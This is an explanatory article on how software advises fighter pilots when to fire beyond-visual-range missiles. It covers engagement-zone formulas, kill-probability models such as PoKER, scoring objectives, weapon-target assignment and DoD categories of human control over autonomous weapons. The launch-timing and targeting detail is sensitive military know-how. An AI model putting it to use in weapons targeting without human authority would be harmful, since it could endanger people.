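# Beyond-visual-range missile engagement: how software advises when to fire, and what human oversight involves

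## What has to be decided before a long-range missile is fired?

Beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat is air-to-air fighting at distances, usually tens of kilometres, where a pilot knows the target only through sensors. The main weapon is a guided missile, which in current fighters usually carries its own radar. Before launch, someone has to determine what the distant object is, whether to attack it, whose permission the attack needs, and when to fire. Software helps with most of these decisions, usually as a decision aid, which estimates, ranks or recommends and leaves the act to a person. Some air-defence systems on ships and on land can go further, to automated engagement, in which software carries out the steps up to and including launch once an operator (the person who controls the weapon) has enabled it or set its limits. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a US programme of uncrewed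 jets that fly with crewed fighters and carry missiles, makes the choice between decision aids and automated engagement a practical one for air combat too.

No fixed distance separates beyond-visual-range (BVR) combat from combat within visual range. Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, say that the boundary depends on the conditions of the fight, and that a fight which begins beyond visual range may end within it. Stillion (2015), in *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, puts the limit of sight at about 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) for a pilot searching without a cue. Sharp central vision covers a cone only about two degrees wide, so a pilot who does not know where to look has to wait until the other aircraft is close enough for the weaker peripheral vision to detect. By the mid-1960s, fighter radars could detect and track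 targets at 15 nautical miles or more.

Weapons changed after the sensors did. Stillion's institute, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, compiled a database of more than 1,450 claimed air-to-air victories since 1965. In the database, guns gave way to short-range heat-seeking missiles and then to BVR missiles, which accounted for most modern engagements by 2015. The database omits shots that missed, so it shows how aircraft were shot down but provides little evidence of how reliable the missiles were.

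Stillion observes that crews now follow the fight through cockpit displays and reports from other aircraft, and much less through what they can see from the canopy. This matters for oversight because a pilot who doubts a recommendation will often have nothing to check it against except the same sensor data it was based on. There is also little experience to draw on. Dantas and colleagues point out that people rarely observe BVR combat and historical data are scarce, so analysts do much of their work in simulation.

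### From first contact to launch

An engagement starts with a detection, either by the aircraft's own radar or by someone else's sensor, which sends its data over a data link (a radio connection between aircraft, or between an aircraft and its missile). Software separates likely aircraft from background noise far faster than a person could. It cannot show an aircraft that no sensor detected, so an empty display is only weak evidence that no aircraft are present.

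Software then combines successive detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. This step is automatic almost everywhere. The software may show two aircraft flying close together as one, or add a new detection to the wrong track, and the symbol on the screen looks normal in either case. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), a paper on an open-source simulator for training air-combat programs, lists whether a radar track is "actionable" among the decisions that make this kind of fighting hard.

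The next step is to decide whether the track is friendly, hostile, neutral or civilian. Software can compare the track with radio replies, flight plans and known signatures, and report how well they match. The data don't show what the people on board intend. A missing reply also proves little, because an enemy aircraft and a friendly one with a broken transponder can both be silent.

Firing also requires permission. Rules of engagement are orders that set when, against whom and with whose permission a force may shoot. Release authority is the right to order a particular weapon fired. A pilot may have that authority from take-off or may have to request it from a controller or commander. Software can turn some of the rules into conditions, such as a boundary on a map or a required level of identification, and show whether a track meets them. It cannot determine whether the commander who approved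 those conditions would still want the shot in a situation nobody foresaw.

These steps do not always come in the same order, and the decision to engage often comes some time before the decision to fire. Dantas and colleagues separate the two decisions in their 2021 study, in which simulated pilots switch between four behaviours. A pilot can patrol around a fixed point, commit to a target, abort by moving away from the main threat, or break, which means making a sudden defensive turn and dive when a missile is on its way. The engagement runs from the first commit to the first abort or break, and the pilot may or may not fire during that period.

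The tool they built on this model takes seventeen inputs and advises on whether to commit. Several inputs describe geometry: distance, the angle between the two aircraft, and their differences in heading, height and speed. Others give the range of each side's missiles, the risk the pilot will accept before and after shooting, and each side's "shot philosophy", a rule fixed in mission planning about how early to launch. Some of the opponent's values are estimates. No input records whether the other aircraft is hostile or whether the pilot has permission to shoot at it, because the scenario settled both in advance by using two opposing pairs of fighters. That is a reasonable simplification for the study's purpose, but a squadron using such a tool would have to get those answers elsewhere.

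Once committed, the pilot has to choose a target and a weapon. Software can rank the tracks by threat, count the remaining missiles and rule out targets beyond their range. The value of keeping a missile in reserve depends on how many more aircraft will appear in the next ten minutes, which the pilot can only guess, even with software.

Calculation helps most with the timing of the launch. The engagement zone is the area around the shooter where a missile launched now could reach the target, given stated assumptions about what the target does. Within it is the no-escape zone, where the missile should hit even a target that turns and flees. Launching early keeps the shooter further from the opponent's missiles, but launching late raises the kill probability, the estimated chance that one missile destroys its target. No pilot could work out these quantities by hand while flying. However, they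 depend on a forecast of the other pilot's behaviour, and *Poker* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on estimating kill probability, names unpredictable manoeuvres by the opponent as one reason the best moment to fire is hard to pick.

### After launch

The AIM-120 AMRAAM is a modern US radar-guided BVR missile that 42 countries have bought, according to *AMRAAM*, a page by the US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR. Before launch, the aircraft sends the missile targeting data through an umbilical (Air Combat Command, *AIM-120 AMRAAM*, 2022). The aircraft's fire-control system uses those data to program the missile's autopilot to reach a region near the target, which the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* calls a "homing basket".

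In the middle part of a long flight, the missile steers by inertial guidance, working out its position from its own measured movements. Because the target keeps moving, the launching aircraft sends updates about it over the data link. When the target comes within range of the missile's own small radar, called the seeker, the missile switches to that and guides itself the rest of the way, a stage engineers call terminal homing. A fuze sets off the warhead when it senses that the target is near. Dantas and colleagues describe a similar division of the whole engagement into four phases: manoeuvring into position, manoeuvring to launch, midcourse guidance and terminal guidance.

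After the shot, the launching side must therefore still decide how long to keep supporting the missile. Air Combat Command describes the weapon as working in a "launch and leave mode", which is accurate for the final stage and for closer shots. At long range, if the launching side stops its support early, the missile flies towards a predicted target position that is no longer being updated. Software can estimate when the seeker will take over and display the time remaining, but it is less certain whether the seeker will then find the right aircraft.

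In a simulated launch from about 16 nautical miles at a target flying straight, Sun and Tan recorded flight times of 28 and 36 seconds under two methods of guidance. They offer the case as a sanity check on their simulator, so the times are only a rough guide to those of a real weapon. Still, an aircraft at 900 kilometres an hour covers 7.5 kilometres in thirty seconds, which is enough for a bystander to enter airspace that was clear at launch. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) addresses this problem in its definition of missiles that lock on after launch. These rely on tactics and procedures "to maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, has only the chosen targets within its view. Neither NAVAIR nor Air Combat Command describes a second identification at that point. A person last judges what the target is before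 launch or, at the latest, at the last update.

Then the pilot has to break off or fire again, probably without anyone on the launching side having seen whether the missile hit. Software can count down to the predicted moment of impact and report that the track has disappeared, but that can happen because the aircraft was destroyed or because it dropped out of the radar's view. Firing a second missile guards against the chance that the aircraft survived, but leaves one fewer for the next opponent.

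### Can it hit, should anyone shoot, and who may order it?

Three questions have to be answered before a long-range missile is fired, and much confusion about these systems comes from treating them as one. The first is whether the missile can hit, which depends on physics and on how the target is likely to react. The second is whether anyone should engage this target, which depends on its identity, the law, the mission and what else the missile may be needed for. The third is who has the authority to order the shot, and the answer is a person or an office.

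A high estimated kill probability is not evidence that an aircraft is a proper target. Dantas and colleagues explain that the outer edge of an engagement zone is commonly calculated for a passive target, and that the chance of success falls when the target manoeuvres. An airliner is large and holds a steady course, so its estimated kill probability would probably be higher than a fighter's at the same distance.

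A track may also be hostile beyond reasonable doubt but out of reach, or hostile and within reach when the commander who can authorize the shot has not done so. The Department of Defense separately lists the persons who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" such weapons, and requires each to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. One pilot may fill all of these roles in a single-seat fighter, but with an uncrewed aircraft they may be split among people in different places. Even a good recommendation to fire does not give any of them new authority.

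The answers also go out of date at different speeds. The missile's reach changes within seconds as the aircraft turn. An identification can stay valid for many minutes, as long as the track still belongs to the same aircraft, and a permission lasts until it expires or someone withdraws it. If a display merged all of these into a single cue to shoot, the operator could not tell which answer was out of date.

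### Dividing control between person and machine

Control over a weapon usually takes one of three forms. A person may approve each shot ("human in the loop"), or supervise while the system selects and engages targets, with the power to stop it ("on the loop"). Or the system may act alone within limits that people set beforehand, such as an area or a period of time ("out of the loop"). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapon systems. Those categories come from the 2023 directive, the latest public version. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days.

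The Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target. Software may find, track and identify candidates, prioritize the selected ones and even handle the "timing of when to fire". So if a pilot designates an enemy fighter and the software then launches at the moment it calculates to be best, the weapon is still semi-autonomous, even though nobody approved the shot at the time of launch. Requiring a person to approve each shot is a stricter standard, and the phrase "human in the loop" can refer to either one.

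The department counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A control that blocks the next launch only partly meets that description if the previous missile is already homing with its own radar.

A single system can also use different arrangements for different steps. According to a 2018 US government white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the appropriate level of human judgement can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system". In an ordinary BVR shot, software already does the tracking without human approval, the pilot selects the target and fires, and the missile does the final homing without human control.

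Research simulators divide the sequence differently. In the standard set-up of Sun and Tan, a learned agent (a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules) chooses heading, height and speed and decides whether to fire, while fixed logic picks the target and the missile. In BVR Gym, an earlier simulator that they compare with their own, the agent only manoeuvres and the launch is automatic. No human takes part in either, but the two simulators show that the manoeuvre, the choice of target and the moment of launch can be separated, so a designer could give any one of them to a person and the rest to software.

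A change in policy can make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous without any change to the machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out its whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still decide whether to attack once the drone has identified a potential target. The Altius is capable enough that it could be an autonomous weapon, but its users reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous one, and they could change that with a new procedure.

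The Department of Defense lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole class, such as every aircraft of one model. A hypothetical case in Just Security involves a tank formation that scatters before the drones sent against it arrive. If the drones then search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the link to the operator's original judgement is arguably broken. A flight of fighters can scatter in seconds, and the directive's definition does not specify how long the operator's selection remains valid after that.

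## How does software estimate whether a missile would hit?

Software is best at estimating whether a missile can reach its target, because the answer depends mostly on physics. Pilots usually get this estimate as an engagement zone, a set of distances on the cockpit display that they compare with the distance to the target. These distances change throughout an engagement, and most depend on an assumption about what the target will do after launch.

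### Maximum range, no-escape zone and minimum range

The display usually marks three distances: the maximum range against a target that keeps flying straight, the edge of the no-escape zone, and the minimum range, below which the missile's systems cannot start working in time. A missile fired from maximum range will most likely miss if the target manoeuvres at all (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2021, *Weapon Engagement Zone Maximum Launch Range Estimation Using a Deep Neural Network*).

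Not all air forces define the outer limit of a missile's range the same way. In *Poker*, Dantas and colleagues describe two sets of terms. In one, the outermost limit is the furthest point the missile can physically reach, having spent all its energy. In the other, it is the greatest distance at which the missile can effectively engage a passive target. They also note that a target can sometimes escape from inside the no-escape zone.

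A simplified model from the US Air Force Research Laboratory makes the effect of angle easy to see. Von Moll and Weintraub (2023), in *Basic Engagement Zones*, put the missile and the target on a flat plane at constant speeds and let the missile fly a total distance R. The target's speed is a fraction μ of the missile's, so while the missile flies R, the target flies μR. The missile can catch the target if the target's position at the end of that time lies within R of the launch point. Leaving out a small allowance for how close counts as a catch, the greatest launch distance is:

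R × (μ cos ξ + √(1 − μ² sin² ξ))

Here ξ is the angle between the target's course and the line from the target to the shooter. If R is 40 kilometres and the missile flies three times as fast as the target, μ is one third. The formula then gives about 53 kilometres for a target flying straight at the shooter, 38 for one crossing at a right angle and 27 for one flying directly away. The same missile therefore has twice the reach against the approaching target as against the departing one.

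*Interception-Driven Inverse Reachability for Engagement Zone Construction* (2026) describes the same result as a shape, the disc of points that the missile can reach, shifted a distance μR in the direction opposite to the target's heading. *Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer* (2025) applies the same shift to a missile that can only turn gradually. The unshifted disc does not depend on the target's speed or course, so a single published range for a missile is a poor guide to any particular shot.

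Real missiles accelerate while the motor burns and slow down afterwards, so launch height and speed matter a great deal. A missile from a fast aircraft starts with more energy, and the thin air at high altitude slows it less. The target's height matters too, because the missile flies the last part of its course through the air at that height.

The 2021 range study by Dantas and colleagues shows roughly how large these effects are. They simulated 50,000 launches of one missile model, varying the height and speed of both aircraft, the shooter's pitch, the target's heading and its bearing from the shooter's nose. The maximum range was below 5.6 nautical miles (10 kilometres) in a quarter of cases and above 16.6 (31 kilometres) in another quarter. Some combinations were unrealistic, such as an aircraft near the ground firing at one at 45,000 feet, so the spread would be narrower in practice.

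The no-escape zone changes for the same reasons, and it also depends on the escape manoeuvre the modeller chose. In this simulator the target turns at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity, and may start the turn some time after launch. A harder or earlier turn would generally make the zone smaller. Minimum range tends to grow when the two aircraft approach each other quickly, because they cover more distance before the missile is ready.

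### Simulation, tables and networks

Engineers have traditionally computed these distances in one of two ways, according to Dantas and colleagues. The aircraft's computer can simulate missile flights repeatedly during the engagement, using the current positions and speeds. More commonly, engineers simulate the flights beforehand and store the results in a table, and the computer interpolates between the nearest entries.

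Live simulation can handle any combination of conditions, but it takes time. The 50,000 launches in the range study took about seven hours on the researchers' machine, or half a second each. To draw one zone for a display, they calculated the range at 241 points, one every half degree across a 120-degree arc. At that rate, drawing the zone would take two minutes, and both aircraft would have moved by then. A faster computer or a simpler missile model would shorten the wait, though a simpler model may also be less accurate.

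Software can look up a value in a table almost instantly. If the table has entries for 20,000 and 30,000 feet, the software uses a value about halfway between them for an aircraft at 25,000 feet. But tables can become very large. One with seven inputs and ten values for each needs ten million entries, and every further input multiplies that by ten. Wider steps between the input values make the table smaller, but interpolation then smooths over any sudden change between two entries.

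A neural network can replace the table with a single function. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the simulated examples, and it can then give an estimate for any combination of inputs. On launches held back from training, the network in the range study had an average error of 0.58 nautical miles (1.1 kilometres), against an average maximum range of about 13 nautical miles. It accounted for 99% of the variation in the results (an R² of 0.99). Before training, the researchers removed all launches with a maximum range above 33.28 nautical miles as outliers, so the error figure leaves out the longest shots, which are of particular interest in BVR combat.

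Errors can also be concentrated in one part of the zone. In *Real-Time Surface-to-Air Missile Engagement Zone Prediction Using Simulation and Machine Learning* (2023), Dantas, Geraldo and colleagues fitted polynomial formulas to 3,000 simulated launches for each of two ground-based missiles, against a target that held its speed and height. Many estimates were wrong by more than 10 per cent, mostly where the aspect angle (the direction the target is pointing relative to the launcher) was 144 degrees or more. An operator looking at a smooth curve on a display could not have told that this part was less reliable than the rest. The researchers then divided the angles into five bands, four of them covering this region, and simulated 5,000 more launches in each.

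Work on the opposite problem, in which an aircraft has to stay out of a zone that is only roughly known, shows more clearly how bad the worst case can be. *Probabilistic Weapon Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer* (Stagg, Peterson and Weintraub, 2025) treats the pursuer's position, heading, speed, range and turning ability as uncertain, each with a bell-shaped distribution. Its benchmark is a Monte Carlo calculation, which draws many random sets of these values and calculates the share in which the pursuer could catch the aircraft. Because that is slow, the paper compares three faster methods with it in 500,000 test cases.

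The simplest method approximates the curved relationship with a straight line. Its error in the estimated probability was below 0.02 in more than half of the cases but 0.92 in the worst case, so it could report near-safety where the benchmark gave near-certain capture, or the reverse. A neural network was far more accurate, with an average error of 0.0009 and a worst case of 0.045. The researchers measured all these errors against their own formula and chosen distributions, so the errors show how well each method approximates that model, not how accurate it would be against a real pursuer.

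### PoKER: from a distance to a probability

A pilot who has only the traditional lines on the display knows that a shot from just inside maximum range is poor and a shot from inside the no-escape zone is good, but most of the difficult decisions involve shots between those ranges. Dantas and colleagues built PoKER (Probability of Kill Estimation Rate) to help with these decisions by giving a kill probability for each position.

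They first simulated 10 million launches, which took about 40 days. Each launch had its own combination of eleven inputs. Eight describe the situation at launch: the height and speed of each aircraft, the shooter's pitch, the target's heading, its bearing from the shooter's nose and the distance between the aircraft. The other three describe how long the target waits before turning, how far it turns and how hard. The simulator recorded how close the missile came to the target, and a separate calculation converted that distance into a kill probability.

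The researchers then removed unlikely combinations and dropped the hardness of the turn as an input because it was strongly correlated with the size of the turn. They trained three kinds of model on 80 per cent of the remaining data and kept the rest for testing. The first, polynomial regression, fits a formula made of powers and products of the inputs. The second, XGBoost, builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The third was a neural network, for which they tried 50 layouts.

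| Model | R² | Mean error (percentage points) | Root-mean-square error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial regression | 67.94% | 11.52 | 17.21 |
| XGBoost | 87.31% | 5.04 | 10.82 |
| Neural network | 94.38% | 2.33 | 7.20 |

The network was the most accurate of the three models on every measure. Statistical tests on five rounds of cross-validation, each holding back a different part of the data, confirmed its lead over polynomial regression but not over XGBoost. Its lead over XGBoost is probably real, because the three models ranked in the same order in every round and five rounds are few for such a test.

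The network's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, is three times its mean error, so its errors must be very uneven. A network that was exactly right in nine cases out of ten and wrong by 23 points in the tenth would have almost the same two figures. The published measures are all averages, so a pilot could not tell from them which launches have large errors or how large the worst error is.

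These figures measure agreement with a simulator, not with real firings. If the simulator overestimated the missile's performance by 20 points, a network that reproduced its results perfectly would make the same error and still have an R² of 100 per cent. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator idealizes the behaviour of both aircraft and omits weather changes and equipment wear. They list electronic warfare as a subject for later work. The missile model is secret, so outsiders cannot check it. A match with the Brazilian Air Force's own simulation environment, which the researchers used for debugging, would not be independent evidence, because the missile model there has the same structure.

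### The input nobody can observe

In the accuracy test, the network's inputs included the target's turn and delay, taken from the same simulation whose result it was predicting. A pilot about to fire does not have this information, because the target has not reacted yet. The 94 per cent figure therefore measures how well the network predicts the simulated result when it is given the target's reaction in advance.

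Someone has to supply these two values before the model can be used in flight. The researchers asked military experts for plausible values and turned the answers into probability distributions. They assume that the target turns by up to 180 degrees to face directly away from the shooter, with a random variation of about 5 per cent, and that the delay is between 15 and 30 seconds, with the typical value depending on which way the target is facing. A separate group of experts then used simulated scenarios to judge whether the values seemed realistic, a procedure called face validation.

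A made-up example shows how much the estimate depends on these choices. Suppose a missile has a 0.9 chance of hitting if the target flies on and a 0.3 chance if it turns away. If the two reactions are equally likely, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. If the target turns away with probability 0.8, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The missile, distance and speeds are the same in both calculations, and only the assumed probability that the target turns away has changed. A rule to fire above 0.5 would allow the shot only in the first case.

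In this example, every ten-point change in the assumed probability of turning away moves the estimate by six points. A four-point change would therefore move it by about as much as the network's mean error of 2.33. More training data could reduce the network's error, but it could improve the assumption only if it came from the opponents in question.

The traditional lines contain the same kind of assumption. Maximum range is calculated as if the target were certain to fly on, and the no-escape zone as if it were certain to make the manoeuvre in the model. PoKER improves on both by treating the target's reaction as a separate, uncertain input. An air force with better information about an opponent could enter different values without retraining the network, as long as those values stayed within the range of the simulations.

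The target pilot's unknown reaction also affects the value of a second missile, because both missiles face the same pilot. In an example where each missile has a 0.60 chance of hitting overall, the chance of at least one hit is 0.99 if the target flies on and 0.51 if it turns away, assuming the misses are otherwise independent. If the two reactions are equally likely, the average is 0.75. Software that treated the two shots as fully independent would calculate 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84, and so overstate the benefit of the second missile.

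### Is the estimate conservative?

Dantas and colleagues describe their treatment of the target as conservative. They write that the estimate allows for the best manoeuvres the target could make and reflects "the most challenging engagement scenarios". For a shooter, a conservative estimate errs on the low side, so that real shots succeed at least as often as the display suggests.

PoKER assumes that the target turns directly away, which makes the missile fly further. Many real targets would turn less or never notice the missile, so PoKER's estimate should be too low for them. For a pilot deciding whether to fire, an estimate that is too low is the safer error.

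By contrast, the assumed delay before the target reacts helps the shooter, and a 30-second delay helps more than a 15-second one. In the launch that Sun and Tan simulated, the missile arrived after about half a minute. Against such a shot, a target with a 15-second delay would do nothing for about half of the missile's flight, and one with a 30-second delay might not react before impact.

The most challenging opponent would surely react sooner than that. The researchers note that a warning receiver may detect the shooter's radar immediately and prompt a quick response, even when the shooter is behind the target, but they set the delay at 15 to 30 seconds to simplify the problem. An uncrewed target could be faster still if its software started the turn as soon as a sensor reported the threat. None of the 10 million simulated launches had a delay below 15 seconds, so the network has no examples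 of a quicker reaction to learn from.

The final model also has no input for how hard the target turns, which weakens the claim a little more. The simulated targets turned at between 1.5 and 5 g, so the model's estimate for a turn of a given size probably reflects a mixture of harder and gentler turns, whereas a worst-case estimate would use the hardest one.

The estimate is therefore conservative about where the target goes but optimistic about when it starts. Which assumption has more influence depends on distance, because a 15-second delay is a small part of a long flight but may decide the result of a short one. The claim would be much stronger if the researchers had repeated the simulations with delays from zero upwards and shown that the estimates hardly changed.

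Whether a model is "conservative" also depends on who uses it. Von Moll and Weintraub call their model conservative because it assumes the pursuer can turn instantly, which makes the zone too large. That is cautious for an aircraft planning a route around the zone, but a shooter who relied on it would fire from too far away. PoKER could cause a similar problem if a pilot used it to judge the danger from an enemy's missile. Its long assumed delay would not fit a pilot who reacts at once, and its assumed turn would understate the danger to a pilot who fails to notice the missile.

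### Predicting the result from launch conditions alone

Other studies by Brazilian researchers indicate how well a model can predict a shot's result without information about how the target reacts. In *Supervised Machine Learning for Effective Missile Launch*, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2022) simulated 7,200 battles between groups of four to six fighters, which followed programmed behaviours that included evading missiles. About 12 per cent of the 153,606 shots destroyed their target. The researchers then trained seven kinds of model to predict each shot's result from eleven facts known at launch or set in the scenario, such as distance, relative heading and the size of the target's radar reflection.

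Because most shots missed, a model that always predicted a miss would have been right 88 per cent of the time. The most accurate model reached 89.5 per cent, but it identified only about a quarter of the kills. The researchers preferred to compare models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted kills that were real with the share of real kills that the model identified. The model with the best F1, 0.465, identified 53 per cent of the kills, and 42 per cent of the kills it predicted were real.

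This is far from the agreement that PoKER's network achieved, although the two results are not directly comparable. The 2022 models predicted a yes or no in battles with many aircraft and chance built into the outcome, while PoKER predicts a probability for one missile and one target. Still, part of the difference probably comes from the missing information about what the target did next.

For *Decision Support System for Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle*, de Lima Filho, Medeiros and Passaro (2021) used data from five years of military exercises with human opponents. They selected 1,489 shots between aircraft of the same type with the same missile, and trained small neural networks on 1,093 of them to predict hits. Five fighter pilots helped choose the eight inputs, which included distance, closing speed and the number of aircraft on each side. The best networks were right about 78 per cent of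 the time in cross-validation. On the 396 shots kept for the final test, the best one was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for always predicting a miss.

That network's predictions of a kill were fairly reliable, with 92 of 120 correct. But it failed to predict 74 of the 166 actual kills, so a pilot who fired only on its advice would have passed up almost half of the successful shots. Unlike PoKER and the 2022 battles, these data include the reactions of real pilots, but a computer simulated the missile shots, as Dantas and colleagues note in the 2022 paper.

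## How does an estimate become advice to engage or fire?

To turn a kill probability into advice, software needs an objective, which sets out what result people want and what they will give up for it. Suppose that destroying a particular aircraft is worth 10 points, and that a missile the pilot might need later is worth 3. Firing is worthwhile on average if the kill probability times 10 is more than 3, so the software should advise firing at any probability above 0.3. If the pilot has one missile left and values it at 7, the threshold rises to 0.7. Whether the software should advise taking a shot with a kill probability of 0.5 therefore depends on the value given to the missile, and improving the missile model would not settle which value is right.

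### Scoring a defensive patrol

The 2021 engagement study by Dantas and colleagues, whose tool advises on whether to commit to a target, is an early example of an explicit objective. Its simulated fighters fly defensive counter-air missions, in which they patrol around a fixed point and keep opponents away from it. The researchers score each moment of a fight with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

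0.2 × (share of missiles left) + 0.4 × (own closeness to the patrol point) + 0.4 × (enemies' distance from the patrol point)

Closeness follows an S-shaped curve, which gives 0.99 to a fighter 8 kilometres from the point and 0.01 to one at 12 kilometres. The enemy term reverses the curve, giving 0.01 at 8 kilometres and 0.99 at 12, and is averaged over all enemy aircraft. The researchers set the three weights on the advice of air-combat specialists.

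These numbers set how much missiles and distance from the patrol point count towards the score. Each fighter carries four missiles, and firing one lowers the score by 0.05. Moving from 8 to 12 kilometres from the patrol point lowers it by 0.39, almost eight times as much as firing a missile. An enemy 13 kilometres from the point lowers the score hardly more than one at 60 kilometres. When both sides are well outside 12 kilometres, the score depends almost entirely on the missile count, and ranges from 0.60 with all four to 0.40 with none. A squadron that had plenty of missiles, or had to keep bombers 50 kilometres away, would want the score calculated differently.

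The researchers ran 3,729 simulated fights of 12 minutes each and extracted 10,316 engagements. They averaged the index over each engagement and trained an XGBoost model to predict that average from the situation at the start.

The predictions accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.802), with a root-mean-square error of 0.054. Always guessing the average score would have given an error of about 0.12, so the model cuts the error by a little over half. The remaining error is about as much as using one missile lowers the score, so a pilot can learn very little from a difference of 0.05 between two predictions.

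The index is a weighted score, although Dantas and colleagues describe it as a probability of success, so a value of 0.6 does not mean that 60 out of 100 such missions succeed. They acknowledge that it does not show which action is better. The model predicts how an engagement will go if the pilot commits, but advising the pilot to commit also requires a comparison with staying on patrol. Under the formula, a fully armed fighter that stays at its patrol point while the enemy is far away scores close to 1, so a direct comparison would nearly always favour staying, at least until the enemy arrived. Someone would have to set a cut-off score for committing, and the study does not propose one.

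The index also does not measure whether the pilot survives. The average stops at the first defensive break, so an engagement can score equally well whether the pilot escapes or dies ten seconds later. The researchers hope the tool could reduce losses, but their objective does not count losses on either side.

Like the tool's inputs, the index does not include identity or legality. If the software counted a stray airliner among the enemies, the airliner would lower the score as much as a bomber at the same distance. The index also leaves out escalation, so a shot that started a war would lower the score by 0.05, the same as any other shot.

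The same research programme does not yet use its hit estimates in some of its objectives. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) presents the engagement and launch-timing aids alongside the group's models of missile range and kill probability. However, the researchers reward the agents they train for favourable angles and speed, and leave adding a kill-probability term to the reward for future work. They also state that everything in the programme runs in simulation.

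### When to fire

The models in the 2022 study of launch timing by Dantas and colleagues only predict whether a shot will kill, but the researchers still have to choose an objective when they decide which model is best. They mainly use F1, which combines precision and recall, because kills were rare in the simulation.

Precision is the share of recommended shots that would kill. Recall is the share of all possible kills that the model recommends. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

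Before any correction for the shortage of kills, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had the best F1, at 0.379. The researchers then resampled the training data to change its mix of kills and misses. One resampling method, SMOTE, blends real kills to create artificial ones until kills and misses are equally common. The random forest trained on that data reached an F1 of 0.465, the highest in the study. The neural network had the highest recall when it was trained with ADASYN, a related method that adds more artificial examples where kills and misses are hard to tell apart.

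The scores are easier to judge when turned into advice, so the last three columns of the table apply each model's precision and recall to 1,000 shots like those in the simulation. About 120 of those shots would kill their target.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Shots advised | Kills among them | Kills passed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.686 | 0.262 | 0.379 | 46 | 31 | 89 |
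| Random forest with SMOTE | 0.415 | 0.528 | 0.465 | 153 | 63 | 57 |
| Neural network with ADASYN | 0.267 | 0.814 | 0.402 | 366 | 98 | 22 |

A pilot who followed the plain random forest would use about 1.5 missiles per kill but hold fire on three quarters of the shots that would have worked. A pilot who followed the neural network would get three times as many kills but use 3.7 missiles for each. The two models give very different advice even though their F1 scores are almost the same, 0.379 and 0.402. All three models would use fewer missiles per kill than the simulated pilots, who fired about eight.

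Dantas and colleagues say that the choice between precision and recall depends on how the model will be used. High precision saves missiles, but good pilots also try hard not to hold back a missile that would have hit, which calls for high recall. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which is reasonable for comparing models but may not suit a particular mission. For example, a fighter defending a city from the last bomber in a raid needs high recall, while one starting a long patrol with three missiles probably needs high precision.

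Even a perfect model of this kind would not find the best moment to fire, because it predicts only whether a missile launched now would kill. A pilot wants to know whether waiting ten seconds would be better. Waiting may raise the kill probability, but it also gives the opponent time to get within firing range. The training data contain only shots that simulated pilots took at a preset percentage of the missile's range, so they do not show what would have happened if the same pilot had waited. The researchers propose studying a sequence of moments in later work.

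### Which missile for which target

With several targets, the software also has to decide how to divide the missiles between them. Researchers in operations research call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the standard objective, which is to make the expected value destroyed as large as possible:

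sum over all targets of: value × (1 − chance that every missile sent at the target misses)

In a simple example, there are two missiles and two targets, A and B. Each missile has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target if fired at A and a 0.5 chance if fired at B. A is worth 10 points and B is worth 6.

- One missile at each gives 10 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.5 = 10.0.
- Both at A gives 10 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 9.1.
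- Both at B gives 6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 4.5.

The software should advise firing one missile at each target. If a commander then decides that B is worth only 3, firing one at each gives 7 + 1.5 = 8.5, while firing both at A still gives 9.1, so the software should advise firing both at A. The advice changed because the commander changed B's value, while the aircraft, missiles and kill probabilities stayed the same.

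A second missile at A adds 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1 points, and a missile at B adds half of B's value, so the advice changes when B is worth 4.2. If a commander values B at "about 4", that estimate is too rough to settle which target should get the missile, but the software will still give a definite answer.

Norkin also describes other objectives. With B worth 3, they lead to three different uses of the same two missiles:

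| Objective | Best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value destroyed | Both at A | 9.1, against 8.5 for one each |
| Expected value destroyed, minus 2.5 points per missile | One at A, keep the other | 4.5, against 4.1 for both at A |
| Expected value destroyed, with at least a 0.5 chance of hitting each target | One each | 8.5; no other choice meets the condition |
| Chance of hitting both targets | One each | 0.35; any other choice gives 0 |

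The last objective does not use the targets' values. It might suit a defender who must stop every missile or bomber, whereas the first would suit one who can accept some losses.

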